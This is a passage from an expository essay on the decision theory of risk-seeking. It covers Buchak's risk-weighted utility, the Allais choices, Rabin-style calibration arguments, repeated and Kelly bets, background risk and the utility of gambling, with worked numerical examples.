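A third agent gives the same answers although each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before. Let u(x) = √x and r(p) = p^0.25. The flip then scores 0.841 × 10 = 8.41, and a sure $50 scores √50 = 7.07. He takes the flip, and the sure amount that would match it is again $70.71. This combination of risk-seeking and diminishing marginal utility, which Alain Chateauneuf and Michèle Cohen studied in 1994, is impossible under expected utility theory.

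Whether this weighting makes an agent risk-seeking also depends on his utility function. Let u(x) = xᵇ and r(p) = pᵃ. If a gamble gives him a prize with probability p and nothing otherwise, he is risk-seeking exactly when a is smaller than b. With square-root utility, a risk function of √p makes him neutral about such gambles, so he seeks them only if a is below 1/2.

The three agents come apart once the worse outcome is better than nothing.

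| Utility | Risk function | Value of $0 or $100 | Value of $50 or $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x/100)² | p | $70.71 | $79.06 |
| x | √p | $70.71 | $85.36 |
| √x | p^0.25 | $70.71 | $90.90 |

Buchak's theory uses differences like these to measure utility separately from attitudes to risk. Suppose that getting $10 instead of $0 in the worse outcome of a coin flip exactly makes up for getting $150 instead of $170 in the better one, and that getting $110 instead of $100 in the worse outcome does too. The same side of the coin gives the worse outcome throughout, so the weights cancel, and the two $10 gains must be equally valuable to the agent. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the agent's probabilities, risk function and utilities, except for the zero and unit of utility, which are arbitrary. If his preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms, Hansson's gambler could use this method to show that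 he has no use for spare books and is not a coward.

The third agent also shows that someone can prefer gambles to certainty without liking every increase in risk. Of three options with an expected value of $75, he scores a sure $75 at 8.66, an even chance of $50 or $100 at 9.53, and a 75% chance of $100, otherwise nothing, at 9.31. He prefers both gambles to the sure amount, but he likes the last option less than the second, of which it is a mean-preserving spread. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016) point out in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* that the weak and strong notions of risk aversion are likewise no longer equivalent under Quiggin's model.

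### Why the weighting may be up to the agent

A formula that fits the second traveller's preferences does not show that they are rational. For that, Buchak argues from the idea that rationality consists in taking good means to one's ends. One can set out the argument in six steps:

1. Decision theory evaluates gambles as means to an agent's ends, whatever those ends are.
2. The agent determines how much each possible outcome is worth to her, and her utilities record this.
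3. She judges how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, and her probabilities record this.
4. These two judgments don't yet tell her which gamble best serves her ends as a whole. She must also decide how far to accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better.
5. Means-end rationality requires that a greater chance of a better outcome count in a gamble's favour, but not that it count in strict proportion to its probability.
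6. So an agent may weight chances by any strictly increasing risk function without failing to take the means to her ends.

The dispute is mostly about the fifth step. A defender of expected utility theory can accept the first four and reply that averaging is the one correct way to make the further decision. Buchak acknowledges that there may be good arguments for averaging, but she claims that the defender needs to give one, because knowing what an agent wants and believes is not enough to show that she should average.

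Buchak adds that rationality does not dictate a single utility function or a single set of beliefs, and so should not dictate a single risk function either. But an agent may want almost anything, whereas she makes a mistake if she knows that a coin is fair and still gives heads a probability of 0.9. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether she may choose her risk function as freely as her ends. Buchak says that the risk function measures how the agent structures the pursuit of her aims, and is neither a belief nor a desire. Some philosophers hold instead that attitudes to risk are desires about chances.

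None of the six steps favours caution. Buchak describes two people who both want as much money as they can get, and who agree on the odds and on the value of each sum. One thinks a small chance of a very high payoff serves that aim better, while the other prefers a high chance of a moderate one. She explicitly allows for agents who care more about the best case than the worst. If the argument works for risk-avoidant people, whose risk functions are convex, it also works for the second traveller.

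The considerations that make it attractive support caution and risk-seeking less equally. A cautious agent can say that she can rely on a guaranteed minimum when she makes other plans. The second traveller can't plan on winning, but he can say that taking the sure $50 rules out getting $100, and that someone who wants as much money as possible has reason to keep the larger sum possible. That explains why the chance matters to him, but expected utility theory already counts it at half the value of the prize. It is harder to say why he should count it at 70.7%, just as it is hard to say why the cautious agent should count it at only 25%.

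Buchak also compares an agent's possible outcomes to people with different amounts of money. For one of her cautious agents, an extra $10 in the worse outcome of a coin flip makes up for losing $20 in the better one, which with linear utility means that r(½) = ⅓. We might similarly accept taking $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off. If r(½) = ⅔ instead, an extra $10 in the better outcome makes up for losing $20 in the worse one. The matching policy would take $20 from the poor to give $10 to the rich, which few people would defend. But the poor person in that policy actually loses the money, whereas only one of a gambler's possible outcomes will happen, and it will happen to the person who chose the gamble. The comparison therefore gives some intuitive support to caution, but it doesn't show that the second traveller is irrational.

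He also need not be thinking wishfully. He can say that the chance of heads is exactly one half and still want the flip at $70. If he believed that the coin was more likely to land on whichever side paid him, he would have a false belief and not a distinctive attitude to risk. Buchak's axiom of strong comparative probability is meant to exclude this. Together with her other axioms, it guarantees that a single set of probabilities fits the agent's preferences, so his estimate of heads does not depend on what heads would pay.

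### The Allais choices

The Allais preferences are the best-known reason to want a theory like this one. In Buchak's version, the chooser draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
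| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people choose A over B but D over C, the same pattern as with the prizes of $2,400 and $2,500. Each pair differs only on the first 11 tickets, where A matches C and B matches D, so the switch violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the principle is that if two options agree whenever some event fails to occur, the preference between them should depend only on what happens when it does occur.

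The conflict with expected utility theory doesn't depend on how much the chooser values money. Let u($0) = 0. Choosing A over B requires 0.10u($5m) to be greater than 0.11u($1m), and choosing D over C requires it to be smaller.

With a risk function the two requirements become

r(0.10)u($5m) > r(0.11)u($1m)

and

[1 − r(0.99)]u($1m) > r(0.10)[u($5m) − u($1m)].

Both can hold only if r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99). This means that raising a probability from 99% to 100% must add more weight than raising it from 10% to 11%. With r(p) = p², the first increase adds 0.0199 and the second adds 0.0021. An agent with this function will make both popular choices if, for instance, $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million.

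A risk-inclined agent can never make both choices. If r is concave, each further percentage point of probability adds no more weight than the one before, so the condition fails whatever the agent's utilities are. When r(p) = √p, for example, the eleventh point adds 0.0154 and the hundredth adds only 0.0050.

The theory does permit him the opposite switch. Suppose the larger prize is $1.03 million instead of $5 million, and the second traveller still values every dollar equally. He values C at about $1,004,500, so he gives up the guaranteed million for it, even though C is worth only $993,000 on average. But he values A at about $325,700 and B at about $331,700, so he takes the smaller prize in the first choice. Ticket 1 can raise his chance of winning at least $1 million from 99% to 100% when most tickets pay a million, and from 10% to 11% when most pay nothing. He hardly cares about the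 first increase but cares more about the second.

Expected utility theory rules out both switches, but only the cautious one seems reasonable to many people. The Allais choices are therefore evidence for giving up the sure-thing principle. The theory that replaces it also allows the second traveller's weighting, but the Allais choices don't directly support that weighting.

A theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000 gives some support to an agent who puts extra weight on the best outcomes. As Buchak reports it, if an expected utility maximiser turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, which is absurdly cautious.

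A parallel result holds for risk-seeking. If an expected utility maximiser with a convex utility curve would accept an even chance of losing $110 or gaining $100, whatever his wealth or debts, he must also accept an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing any sum. Someone who mildly likes slightly unfair bets need not be that reckless, and a risk function can describe him without implying that he is. If his utility is linear and r(½) = 0.53, he accepts the first bet but would risk no more than about $1,128 for an even chance of gaining $1,000.

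Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, points out that Rabin's condition is demanding when applied to a single person at a single time, because it concerns what she now prefers for herself at many levels of wealth she doesn't have. Armendt might refuse the $110 bet today but says he would take it if he were $100,000 richer, and then the absurd conclusion does not follow. The same goes for the gambler, who may like slightly unfair bets only while he can afford them.

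### One risk function for all stakes

Armendt mainly doubts the demand that each agent use the same risk function for every choice. He compares it to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the posted speed limit however they like, as long as they always do so in the same way. Such a law is more lenient than one that requires everyone to keep to the limit, but it is natural to ask why drivers should be so consistent.

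Armendt imagines two gambles with the same probabilities. In one, the agent gains or loses 10 units of utility, where gaining 10 units is like finding $100. In the other, the agent gains or loses a billion units, where the loss is like being tortured to death. Because the payoffs are already in utility, the shape of the agent's utility curve can't explain a difference in attitude between the two. Yet he sees nothing obviously irrational in being more cautious about the second.

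The point matters more for someone who is risk-inclined. In an even gamble, the second traveller gives the win a weight of 0.707 and the loss a weight of 0.293, so he would risk up to 2.4 units of utility to gain one. He must accept the same ratio at any stakes, even risking 2.4 billion units to gain a billion. People who enjoy long odds at small stakes rarely want to gamble that way with their lives, and a single concave risk function cannot represent that difference.

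According to Armendt, Buchak replies in her book *Risk and Rationality* that gambles with small and large stakes are comparable with each other, and that this would be hard to explain if different norms governed them. Armendt answers that comparability can't be the only source of the single risk function, and that one norm could permit different degrees of sensitivity to risk for different ranges of stakes. But some gambles might pay either 10 units or a billion, and a theory with a separate risk function for each range would need a rule for which function applies to them.

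He also suggests that a reference point might matter. Buchak says an agent may care about her strategy as a whole. A strategy has a starting point, so perhaps she weighs a loss differently from an equal gain. No single risk function can capture all the ways people do this.

### A coin flip between equals

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, share Armendt's worry about stakes and add a second objection based on betweenness. According to this principle, an agent who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either option and a coin flip to decide between them. Betweenness follows from the independence axiom but is weaker, since it concerns only mixtures of the two options themselves.

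The second traveller violates it. He values a 25% chance of $100 at √0.25 × $100 = $50, so he is indifferent between that gamble and a sure $50. Now let a fair coin decide which of them he gets. His chance of at least $50 is 62.5% and his chance of $100 is 12.5%, so he values the coin flip at

√0.625 × 50 + √0.125 × 50 = 39.5 + 17.7 = $57.20.

When the coin lands, he has either a sure $50 or a 25% chance of $100, each worth $50 to him. He would then pay up to $7.20 to flip again, and after that flip he would have the same reason to pay for another.

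The extra $7.20 comes from Jensen's inequality, applied this time to probabilities. The sure $50 gives him a 100% chance of at least $50, which has a weight of 1, and the gamble gives him a 25% chance, which has a weight of 0.5. Those weights average 0.75. Flipping a coin between the two options gives him the average of the chances, 62.5%, which has a weight of 0.79. Likewise, his chance of $100 has a weight of 0.354 with the coin flip, while its weights under the two separate options average 0.25. A concave risk function always gives the average of two chances at least as much weight as the average of their weights, so a risk-inclined agent tends to welcome extra randomness between options he values equally.

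A convex function has the opposite effect. An agent with r(p) = p² is indifferent between a sure $50 and a 70.7% chance of $100, but values a coin flip between them at only $42.70. She would pay to avoid letting a coin decide, which most people regard as a harmless way to choose. In *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, Doody (2023) argues that defenders of such preferences might be able to answer the resulting worries, but only by accepting some drawback.

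Buchak's account of structure suggests a reply to the case for betweenness. She defends agents who care about how all the possible outcomes fit together, whereas the case for betweenness assumes that a gamble's value depends only on the value of what the agent will hold after each result of the coin. Before the coin lands, the second traveller faces a gamble with three outcomes, and its structure differs from that of either option alone. He values that structure more highly, just as he values the original flip above its average.

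This reply explains why he wants the first flip, but it is less convincing about the second. The structure he pays for disappears each time the coin lands, and he gains nothing he didn't already have. Whether he can avoid paying repeatedly depends on how he plans his later choices, which raises the wider problem of dynamic inconsistency.

Williamson and Bottomley prefer weighted-linear utility theory, an existing alternative for which they offer a new interpretation. It attaches a positive weight w(x) to each outcome and divides by the total weight, so that a gamble's value is

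V = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

If an outcome's weight doesn't depend on its rank, the formula gives expected utility. If better outcomes get extra weight, the agent can be risk-seeking even if its utility is linear.

Suppose the prizes lie between $0 and $100, with u(x) = x and w(x) = 1 + x/100. The $100 outcome then has twice the weight of the $0 outcome, and the agent values a coin flip between them at about $66.67. She is indifferent between a sure $50 and a one-in-three chance of $100, and she values a coin flip between those two at exactly $50. In general, if two gambles each have value V, the numerator of each fraction is V times the denominator. Mixing the gambles averages the numerators and averages the denominators, so their ratio is still V.

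Her attitude also changes with the stakes. She values an even chance of $1 or nothing at just over 50 cents, because the weights of $0 and $1 are almost the same. So an agent can be nearly risk-neutral about small sums and strongly risk-seeking about $100, or the reverse with different weights, without a separate risk function for each range of amounts.

But the weights must also be limited. Suppose the same agent, using the same rule for weights, faces prizes up to $1,000. She values a gamble with a 90% chance of $1,000 and a 10% chance of nothing at $990. If the bad outcome improves from nothing to $100, its weight doubles, and the gamble's value falls to about $982. She would turn down a free improvement, which violates stochastic dominance. To prevent this, w(x)[u(x) − V] must rise with x for every value V that a gamble can have. Buchak's theory requires no such link between weights and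 utilities, because any strictly increasing risk function respects dominance whatever the stakes.

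## When acting as if risk-neutral is best

Like the agent in the weighted-linear example, most agents who follow expected utility theory are nearly risk-neutral about small sums. An agent can therefore like risk and still make almost all of the choices that a risk-neutral agent would, because stakes are often small, similar choices recur, and people already carry many other risks.

### What a small bet is worth

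Suppose a woman with $100,000 and Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility faces an even chance of winning or losing $100. She finds this as good as having √(100,100 × 99,900) = $99,999.95 for sure, so the risk costs her five cents. Raising the stakes 100-fold, to $10,000, raises that cost about 10,000-fold, to about $501.

Risk-seeking fades in the same way. A man who also has $100,000, but whose utility is the square of his wealth, would pay at most about five cents to take the $100 bet, because taking it is as good to him as having $100,000.05 for sure.

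To see why, let w be an agent's wealth and X a small gamble. If the utility curve is smooth, then

E[u(w + X)] ≈ u(w) + u′(w)E[X] + ½u″(w)E[X²],

where u′ is the slope of the curve and u″ measures how fast the slope changes. The agent's attitude to risk appears only in the last term. If we halve the stakes, the middle term halves but the last term falls to a quarter, so for small enough stakes the average gain or loss settles the matter. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, credit Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt with the result for cautious agents, who accept any favourable gamble once someone scales it down far enough. A risk-seeking agent likewise refuses any unfavourable gamble at small enough stakes.

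This fails where the curve jumps or is flat. The traveller who is one dollar short of her train fare should accept terrible odds on a one-dollar bet, because her utility jumps at the fare. The agent with utility (x/100)² valued the $100 flip at $70.71 because his curve started at zero winnings, where it is flat. If the same curve applied to his total wealth and he had $100,000, he would value the flip at $50.01.

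### Rabin's theorem and its mirror image

An expected utility maximiser could still have a strong taste for small gambles if his utility curve bent sharply enough at every level of wealth. Rabin's theorem shows what that would cost. One can prove in four steps that a cautious agent who always rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 would not risk $1,000 at even odds for any gain:

1. At wealth w, let D be the utility she would lose with her last $100. Since she rejects the bet, the next $110 would add at most D.
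2. Her curve flattens as it rises, so the upper $100 of that $110 adds at most 10/11 of D.
3. At wealth w + 110 her last $100 is therefore worth at most (10/11)D, and the first two steps apply again. Successive gains of $110 are worth at most D, (10/11)D, (10/11)²D and so on. However many there are, they add up to at most 11D.
4. Below w, the same reasoning makes successive losses of $110 cost at least 1.1D, 1.21D, 1.331D and so on. Nine of them, or $990, cost at least 14.9D, which is more than any gain could make up for.

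The parallel result for risk-seeking follows if we turn the graph of the utility function through half a circle. Let u be a convex utility function and define v(x) = −u(−x), which is concave. Suppose the agent with u accepts an even chance of losing $110 or gaining $100 at every wealth w, so that

u(w − 110) + u(w + 100) ≥ 2u(w).

In terms of v, this says that

v(−w + 110) + v(−w − 100) ≤ 2v(−w).

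An agent with v would thus reject Rabin's bet at wealth −w. Since w can be any amount, she would reject it everywhere, and by the theorem she would also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining G, however large G is. Turning the graph back gives

u(w + 1,000) + u(w − G) > 2u(w),

so the agent with u accepts an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing G.

The conclusion is absurd even if he cannot go into debt. If he has $100,000 and accepts the small bet whenever he can cover the loss, he must be willing to risk the whole $100,000 for a 50% chance of winning $1,000.

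Limiting the range of wealth does not help much. Mu and colleagues cite a version in which a cautious agent rejects the $100-or-$110 bet only when she has less than $300,000. If she has less than $290,000, she must then also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter 2006) reports a reply from James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argue that Rabin's problem arises only if utility is assigned to wealth instead of income. A gambler could likewise say that his utility depends on what he wins or loses in each bet. But he would then rank the same two final fortunes differently depending on how much of each he counted as winnings. If he wants money only for what it will buy, it is hard to see why the amount he counts as winnings should matter to him.

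A risk function avoids the problem better. The second traveller, with r(p) = √p, values an even chance of winning or losing $100 at $41.42, and an even chance of winning or losing $1 at 41 cents. The extra value he places on a gamble shrinks in proportion to the stakes, not to their square, so it never becomes negligible relative to them. He also accepts the bet that loses $110 or gains $100, but the first step of the proof does not apply to him. He accepts because of the weight he gives to winning, so we can't infer that his next $100 is worth more to him than his last $110. The value of a dollar stays the same for him, so there is no increase to compound as the stakes grow.

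Buchak takes this as evidence that expected utility theory conflates two kinds of reasons, those about particular outcomes and those about a gamble as a whole. But Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility theory. Mu and colleagues describe this result as concerning cautious agents who reject a small favourable gamble whatever other risks they carry. So the second traveller's taste for small gambles may escape such arguments only while he considers each gamble alone.

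### A hundred bets

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson argued that the two answers conflict. If the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach along the way, he would refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 had gone, and so should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

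Samuelson's argument defends some risk-seeking agents against the charge that repeating a bet would expose their mistake. For example, an agent with the exponential utility function u(x) = e^(x/500) values an even chance of winning $100 or losing $120 at $2, although it loses $10 on average. He values a hundred plays at $200, although they lose $1,000 on average. He makes the same choice each time because his willingness to bet doesn't depend on what he has already won or lost. Wilkinson notes in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that under expected utility theory only linear and exponential utility functions have this property.

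By the mirror image of Rabin's theorem, an agent who takes the same unfavourable bet at every level of wealth would also accept an even chance of winning $350 or losing any sum, however large. Such an agent treats repeated bets consistently but is reckless about large losses.

Other expected utility maximisers may be risk-averse enough to refuse each gamble in a long series singly, yet accept the series as a whole. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* uses a theorem of Stephen Ross about such series, in which the gambles are independent and each is favourable on average. The result requires that the series is long enough, that no single gamble dominates the rest, and that the agent's utility falls more slowly than exponentially as her losses grow.

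Reflecting the utility function again gives the result for risk-seeking. If an agent's utility rises more slowly than any exponential as her winnings grow, she will refuse a long enough series of unfavourable gambles even if she likes each one. Utility that rises with the square of money meets this condition. Zhao regards agents with exponential utility as extraordinary, and some are. An agent with u(x) = 4ˣ, where x is in dollars, prefers a one-in-1,000 chance of $10 to a sure $5. But if x is in millions of dollars, such an agent may look ordinary in daily life.

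The second traveller's attitude to the same bet changes more visibly. The table shows how much he values several plays when he treats them as one gamble.

| Number of plays | Average result | His value for the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$10 | $36 |
| 4 | −$40 | $93 |
| 16 | −$160 | $142 |
| 100 | −$1,000 | −$228 |
| 400 | −$4,000 | about −$2,450 |

The average total loss grows in proportion to the number of plays, but the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number. Over a long series, the total is close to normally distributed, and his risk function adds about 0.7 standard deviations to its average. With 100 plays, the standard deviation is $1,100, so the function adds about $772 to an average of −$1,000.

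Samuelson's step from 100 bets to 99 fails for him. He would accept the hundredth bet on its own however the others had gone, but he prefers no bets to a hundred. This is another violation of the independence axiom, because his ranking of the whole series does not follow from how he would rank his options after each possible result. He still prefers any number of bets up to 59 to none, and likes 16 best.

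### Whether to judge the bets together

If he decides on each play separately, he will accept all 100, because he values each at $36. He will then have chosen a series that he values at −$228, when he could have declined every play or stopped after 16.

Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that this is a general problem for Buchak's theory. Under common assumptions about how agents choose over time, a rational agent is guided by her attitude to whole courses of action, and over a long course the theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. A defender could let agents consider each choice in isolation, but then an agent's behavior would depend on how she happens to divide up her choices, and the theory would no longer describe a steady disposition toward risk.

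The second traveller has little basis for objecting to treating the 100 bets as one gamble, since all the winnings go into the same pocket and he wants as much money as possible. And if he takes a single bet because he cares about how all its possible outcomes fit together, as Buchak allows, he can't easily ignore the larger gamble it belongs to.

Judging the bets together also requires him to stick to that judgment. After 16 plays he faces the same bet with the same risk function, and another 16 plays look as good to him as the first 16 did. Zhao favours resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best long-term plan and follows it even when a different choice would look better on its own. If resolute choice is psychologically possible, Zhao argues, it is irrational to end up with a worse series when a better one was available.

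According to older long-run arguments, maximising expected utility gives better results in the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these arguments fell somewhat out of favour as realism about utility did. Zhao's version avoids one of their weaknesses because it doesn't assume that the average result will come about. It depends only on which series the agent prefers, given every way that the series might turn out.

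Zhao focuses mainly on moral choices. Suppose an avalanche has trapped ten hikers, and a rescuer can either save four for certain or take an even chance of saving all ten. Many people would save the four. But if hundreds of rescuers faced similar choices, nearly everyone would want them all to take the even chance, which saves five on average. Zhao concludes that each rescuer should take it.

A risk-seeking rescuer gets the opposite correction. With the second traveller's risk function, she would prefer a 30% chance of saving all ten to saving four for certain. If a hundred rescuers chose as she does, they would save an average of 300 people instead of 400, and they would have about a 1% chance of saving more than 400. So, as a general policy, she would rather they all took the safe option.

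Zhao argues that the rescuer should follow the best general policy even though her choice won't affect the other rescuers, because otherwise she would be making an unjustified exception for herself. This argument depends on a view about morality and fairness, and it gives a lone gambler no reason to change his behavior.

The rescues must be independent here too. If a single coin flip decided all hundred, either everyone would be saved or no one would, and repetition would give a cautious or risk-seeking agent no new reason to choose by the average outcome.

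Wilkinson proves that, given enough independent repetitions, an agent with any continuous risk function will prefer the option with the higher average. He also points out that if two options have the same average, the preference never has to reverse. The second traveller, for example, will always prefer coin flips for $100 to the same number of sure $50 payments, though the premium he puts on each flip falls from $20.71 when there is one flip to about $3.50 when there are a hundred.

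"Eventually" may also mean longer than anyone lives. Suppose a ticket costs $10 and gives a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, and the second traveller could buy one every day for 30 years. Buying them all would lose him about $98,600 on average. Yet if he treats all 10,957 tickets as a single gamble, he values it at about $3,000 more than buying none, because he still gives the chance of winning at least once nearly ten times its probability.

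A lifetime of small choices does little to offset one very large one. Wilkinson mentions Harry Truman's decision to use atomic bombs and Norman Borlaug's decision to develop new breeds of wheat. He argues that a theory which departs from expected value only in such cases is still a real alternative, because these are the cases where a mistake matters most. By the same reasoning, an agent can still be distinctively risk-seeking in her few greatest decisions. She is also most exposed in those decisions, because later choices are unlikely to make up for a bad result.

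### Risks the agent already carries

Even a single small bet adds to uncertainty the agent already faces. Mu and colleagues give the example of an investor with $100,000 in an index fund, whose wealth has a standard deviation of about $1,000 after a day and about $15,000 after a year.

Suppose the second traveller's wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000, and someone offers him the bet that wins $100 or loses $120. Taking it would raise the standard deviation to only about $1,006. He values the extra spread at about $4, which is less than the bet's average loss of $10. If he considers his total wealth, he should therefore refuse the bet, even though he would value it at $36 in isolation. A standard deviation of about $420 in his wealth is enough to make him refuse.

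With some background risks, every agent who respects stochastic dominance must choose the gamble with the higher average. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) proved in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if gamble X has a higher average than gamble Y, there is some independent risk Z for which X + Z dominates Y + Z. No independent risk can make the gamble with the lower average dominate.

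Without background risk, X may give a better chance than Y of reaching some levels of wealth and a worse chance of reaching others. Added up over all levels, these differences equal the mean of X minus the mean of Y. Because X has the higher mean, the levels at which it does better outweigh the rest. A widely spread background risk averages the differences over nearby levels. The difficult part of the proof is finding a background risk that makes the averaged difference favour X at every level.

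Background wealth can do this only if extreme results are likely enough, so wealth with fixed upper and lower limits generally won't work, and neither will a normal distribution. However, a mixture that is almost normal can work. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10, the three economists construct a suitable background with a standard deviation of $3,525, in which 99% of the weight is on a normal distribution.

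The philosopher Christian Tarsney independently found examples in which adding background uncertainty makes one gamble dominate another, and he proposed dominance as a general principle of choice. In his view, the principle supports much ordinary reasoning about expected value but lets agents refuse a gamble whose high average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

Mu and colleagues calculated how much background risk is enough. They measure the riskiness of a favourable gamble X by the number R for which

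E[e^(−X/R)] = 1.

For the bet that loses $100 or gains $110, R is about $1,101. The number S measures the background risk, and is larger when the chance of a bad result falls more slowly as the result gets worse. Whenever R is no greater than S, accepting the gamble dominates rejecting it. This holds for cautious agents, risk-seeking agents and agents who use a risk function. If the background risk follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, a standard deviation of $1,557 is enough for this bet. If it follows a logistic distribution, $1,997 is enough.

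Since both distributions are symmetric, we can again swap gains and losses. Once the background risk reaches those levels, refusing an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $110 dominates accepting it. A gambler who accepts lowers his chance of reaching every level of total wealth. If he cares about total wealth, he fails the dominance test, although he would pass it if he had no other risks.

The exchange also means that the requirement for a risk-seeking agent concerns how slowly the chance of very high wealth falls off, rather than the chance of very low wealth, as it does for a cautious agent. Mu and colleagues extend their result to normal distributions when limited liability caps the agent's losses. This cap doesn't change the upper tail, so a risk-seeking agent with normally distributed wealth can still take the bet without violating dominance.

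The bet improves only the agent's chance of ending more than about 13 standard deviations (of $15,000 each) above his average. That is worth an average loss of $5 only to an agent who cares about almost nothing but the best case.

People often ignore these background risks. In a study that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of a bank's clients turned down a hypothetical even chance of gaining $550 or losing $500, though their median wealth exceeded $10 million. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who turn down such gambles are either violating dominance or framing the gamble narrowly (judging it apart from their other risks). A gambler who repeatedly takes slightly unfair bets while holding a large portfolio of shares is probably also doing one of these, but by accepting gambles rather than refusing them.

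The pressure to act as if risk-neutral weakens as the stakes rise. A bet ten times as large requires ten times as much background risk, so the symmetric version, with losses of $1,100 and gains of $1,000, requires Laplace-distributed background risk with a standard deviation of $15,569. This background risk must also be independent of the bet, and someone who wagers most of what she owns has little of it left.

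### When the winnings become the next stake

In a series of $100 bets, each result adds to or subtracts from the total. Repetition has a very different effect when an agent bets what she has just won.

Suppose a woman with $1,000 can make ten bets in a row. Each has a 60% chance of doubling whatever she stakes and a 40% chance of losing it. If she always stakes everything, each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2, and ten bets multiply it by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. But a single loss leaves her with nothing, so her chance of finishing with $1,024,000 is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

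In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed staking the fraction of wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If p is the chance of winning an even-money bet and f is the fraction staked, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is largest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, she should stake 20% each time.

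| Stake on each bet | Average final wealth | Result with six wins and four losses | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $6,192 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $1,480 | $1,223 | $107 |

Over a long enough series of bets, someone who stakes the Kelly fraction, a policy that looks risk-averse in money, will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes any other fixed fraction. The law of large numbers applies here to the logarithm of wealth, because each result multiplies the bettor's wealth instead of adding to it. Zhao's theorem does not cover the all-in strategy, because the last bets of a winning run are large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

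For the second traveller, such a series strengthens the taste for risk that a hundred separate bets weakened. Suppose each all-in bet has only a 40% chance of doubling his money. He values one bet at 2√0.4, or 1.26 times his stake, and ten in a row at 10.5 times, though on average ten in a row would leave him with about 11% of his money. Unlike a bold player, he has no target to reach.

Accepting a 99.4% chance of ruin can serve an agent's own aims. Suppose the woman with $1,000 plans to give away whatever she has after the tenth bet, and each dollar would do as much good as the one before. If she wants to do as much good as possible on average, she should stake everything each time. That average already includes the later bets she would miss after a loss. Betting the Kelly fraction would give her a much better chance of doing some good, but at most $6,192 worth. Neither strategy dominates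 the other, and staking everything is not a series of trades that leaves her worse off for certain.

Samuelson made a similar objection to treating Kelly's rule as a requirement for everyone. A strategy that almost certainly leaves an agent ahead of her rivals need not have the highest expected utility for her. Kelly's rule does maximize her expected utility if her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. But if she values each dollar equally, a small chance of a fortune can outweigh the near-certainty of falling behind.

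Her plan would be self-defeating if it had no last bet. If she staked everything again after each win, forever, she would lose it all with probability one, even though each round raises her expected wealth by 20%. She would never reach a point at which she could spend or give away the money, so keeping her original $1,000 would dominate playing.

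## Enjoying the gamble itself

The gamblers considered so far play for money or for what it will buy. Others also enjoy waiting to see whether they have won. For them, a bet that loses money on average may still be worth making, just as a concert may be worth the price of a ticket. But decision theorists have found this pleasure hard to fit into a theory of rational choice.

### Why expected utility theory leaves the pleasure out

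Suppose Clara values every dollar equally and enjoys taking any gamble as much as she would enjoy an extra $5. A coin flip for $100 or nothing is then worth $55 to her, so she prefers it to a sure $54. Now suppose she gets her chosen option only if the first section's door opens, which happens one time in five. Both options are now gambles, so either one gives her the $5 of enjoyment. The flip becomes a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 + $5 = $15, and the sure money becomes a 20% chance of $54, worth $10.80 + $5 = $15.80. She now prefers the chance of $54, and this switch violates the independence axiom.

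Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in 1944 that a "specific utility of gambling" could not "be formulated free of contradiction on this level". A gamble's expected utility comes entirely from the utilities of its possible outcomes, so it leaves out any utility from the act of gambling itself. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, argued that people had often misinterpreted these utilities because they paid too little attention to this omission.

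Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, point to a later passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that one could account for the pleasure of gambling by dropping the assumption that only the overall probability of each outcome matters, and not the number of stages that lead to it. Someone who enjoys suspense might then prefer a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads twice in a row to a single draw with a 25% chance of $100, because if the first toss lands heads, she gets to hope again.

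A simpler remedy is to add a term for the pleasure of gambling. *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* (Fishburn, 1980) uses one utility function to rank sure things against each other and gambles against each other. The extra term matters only when the agent compares a gamble with a sure thing.

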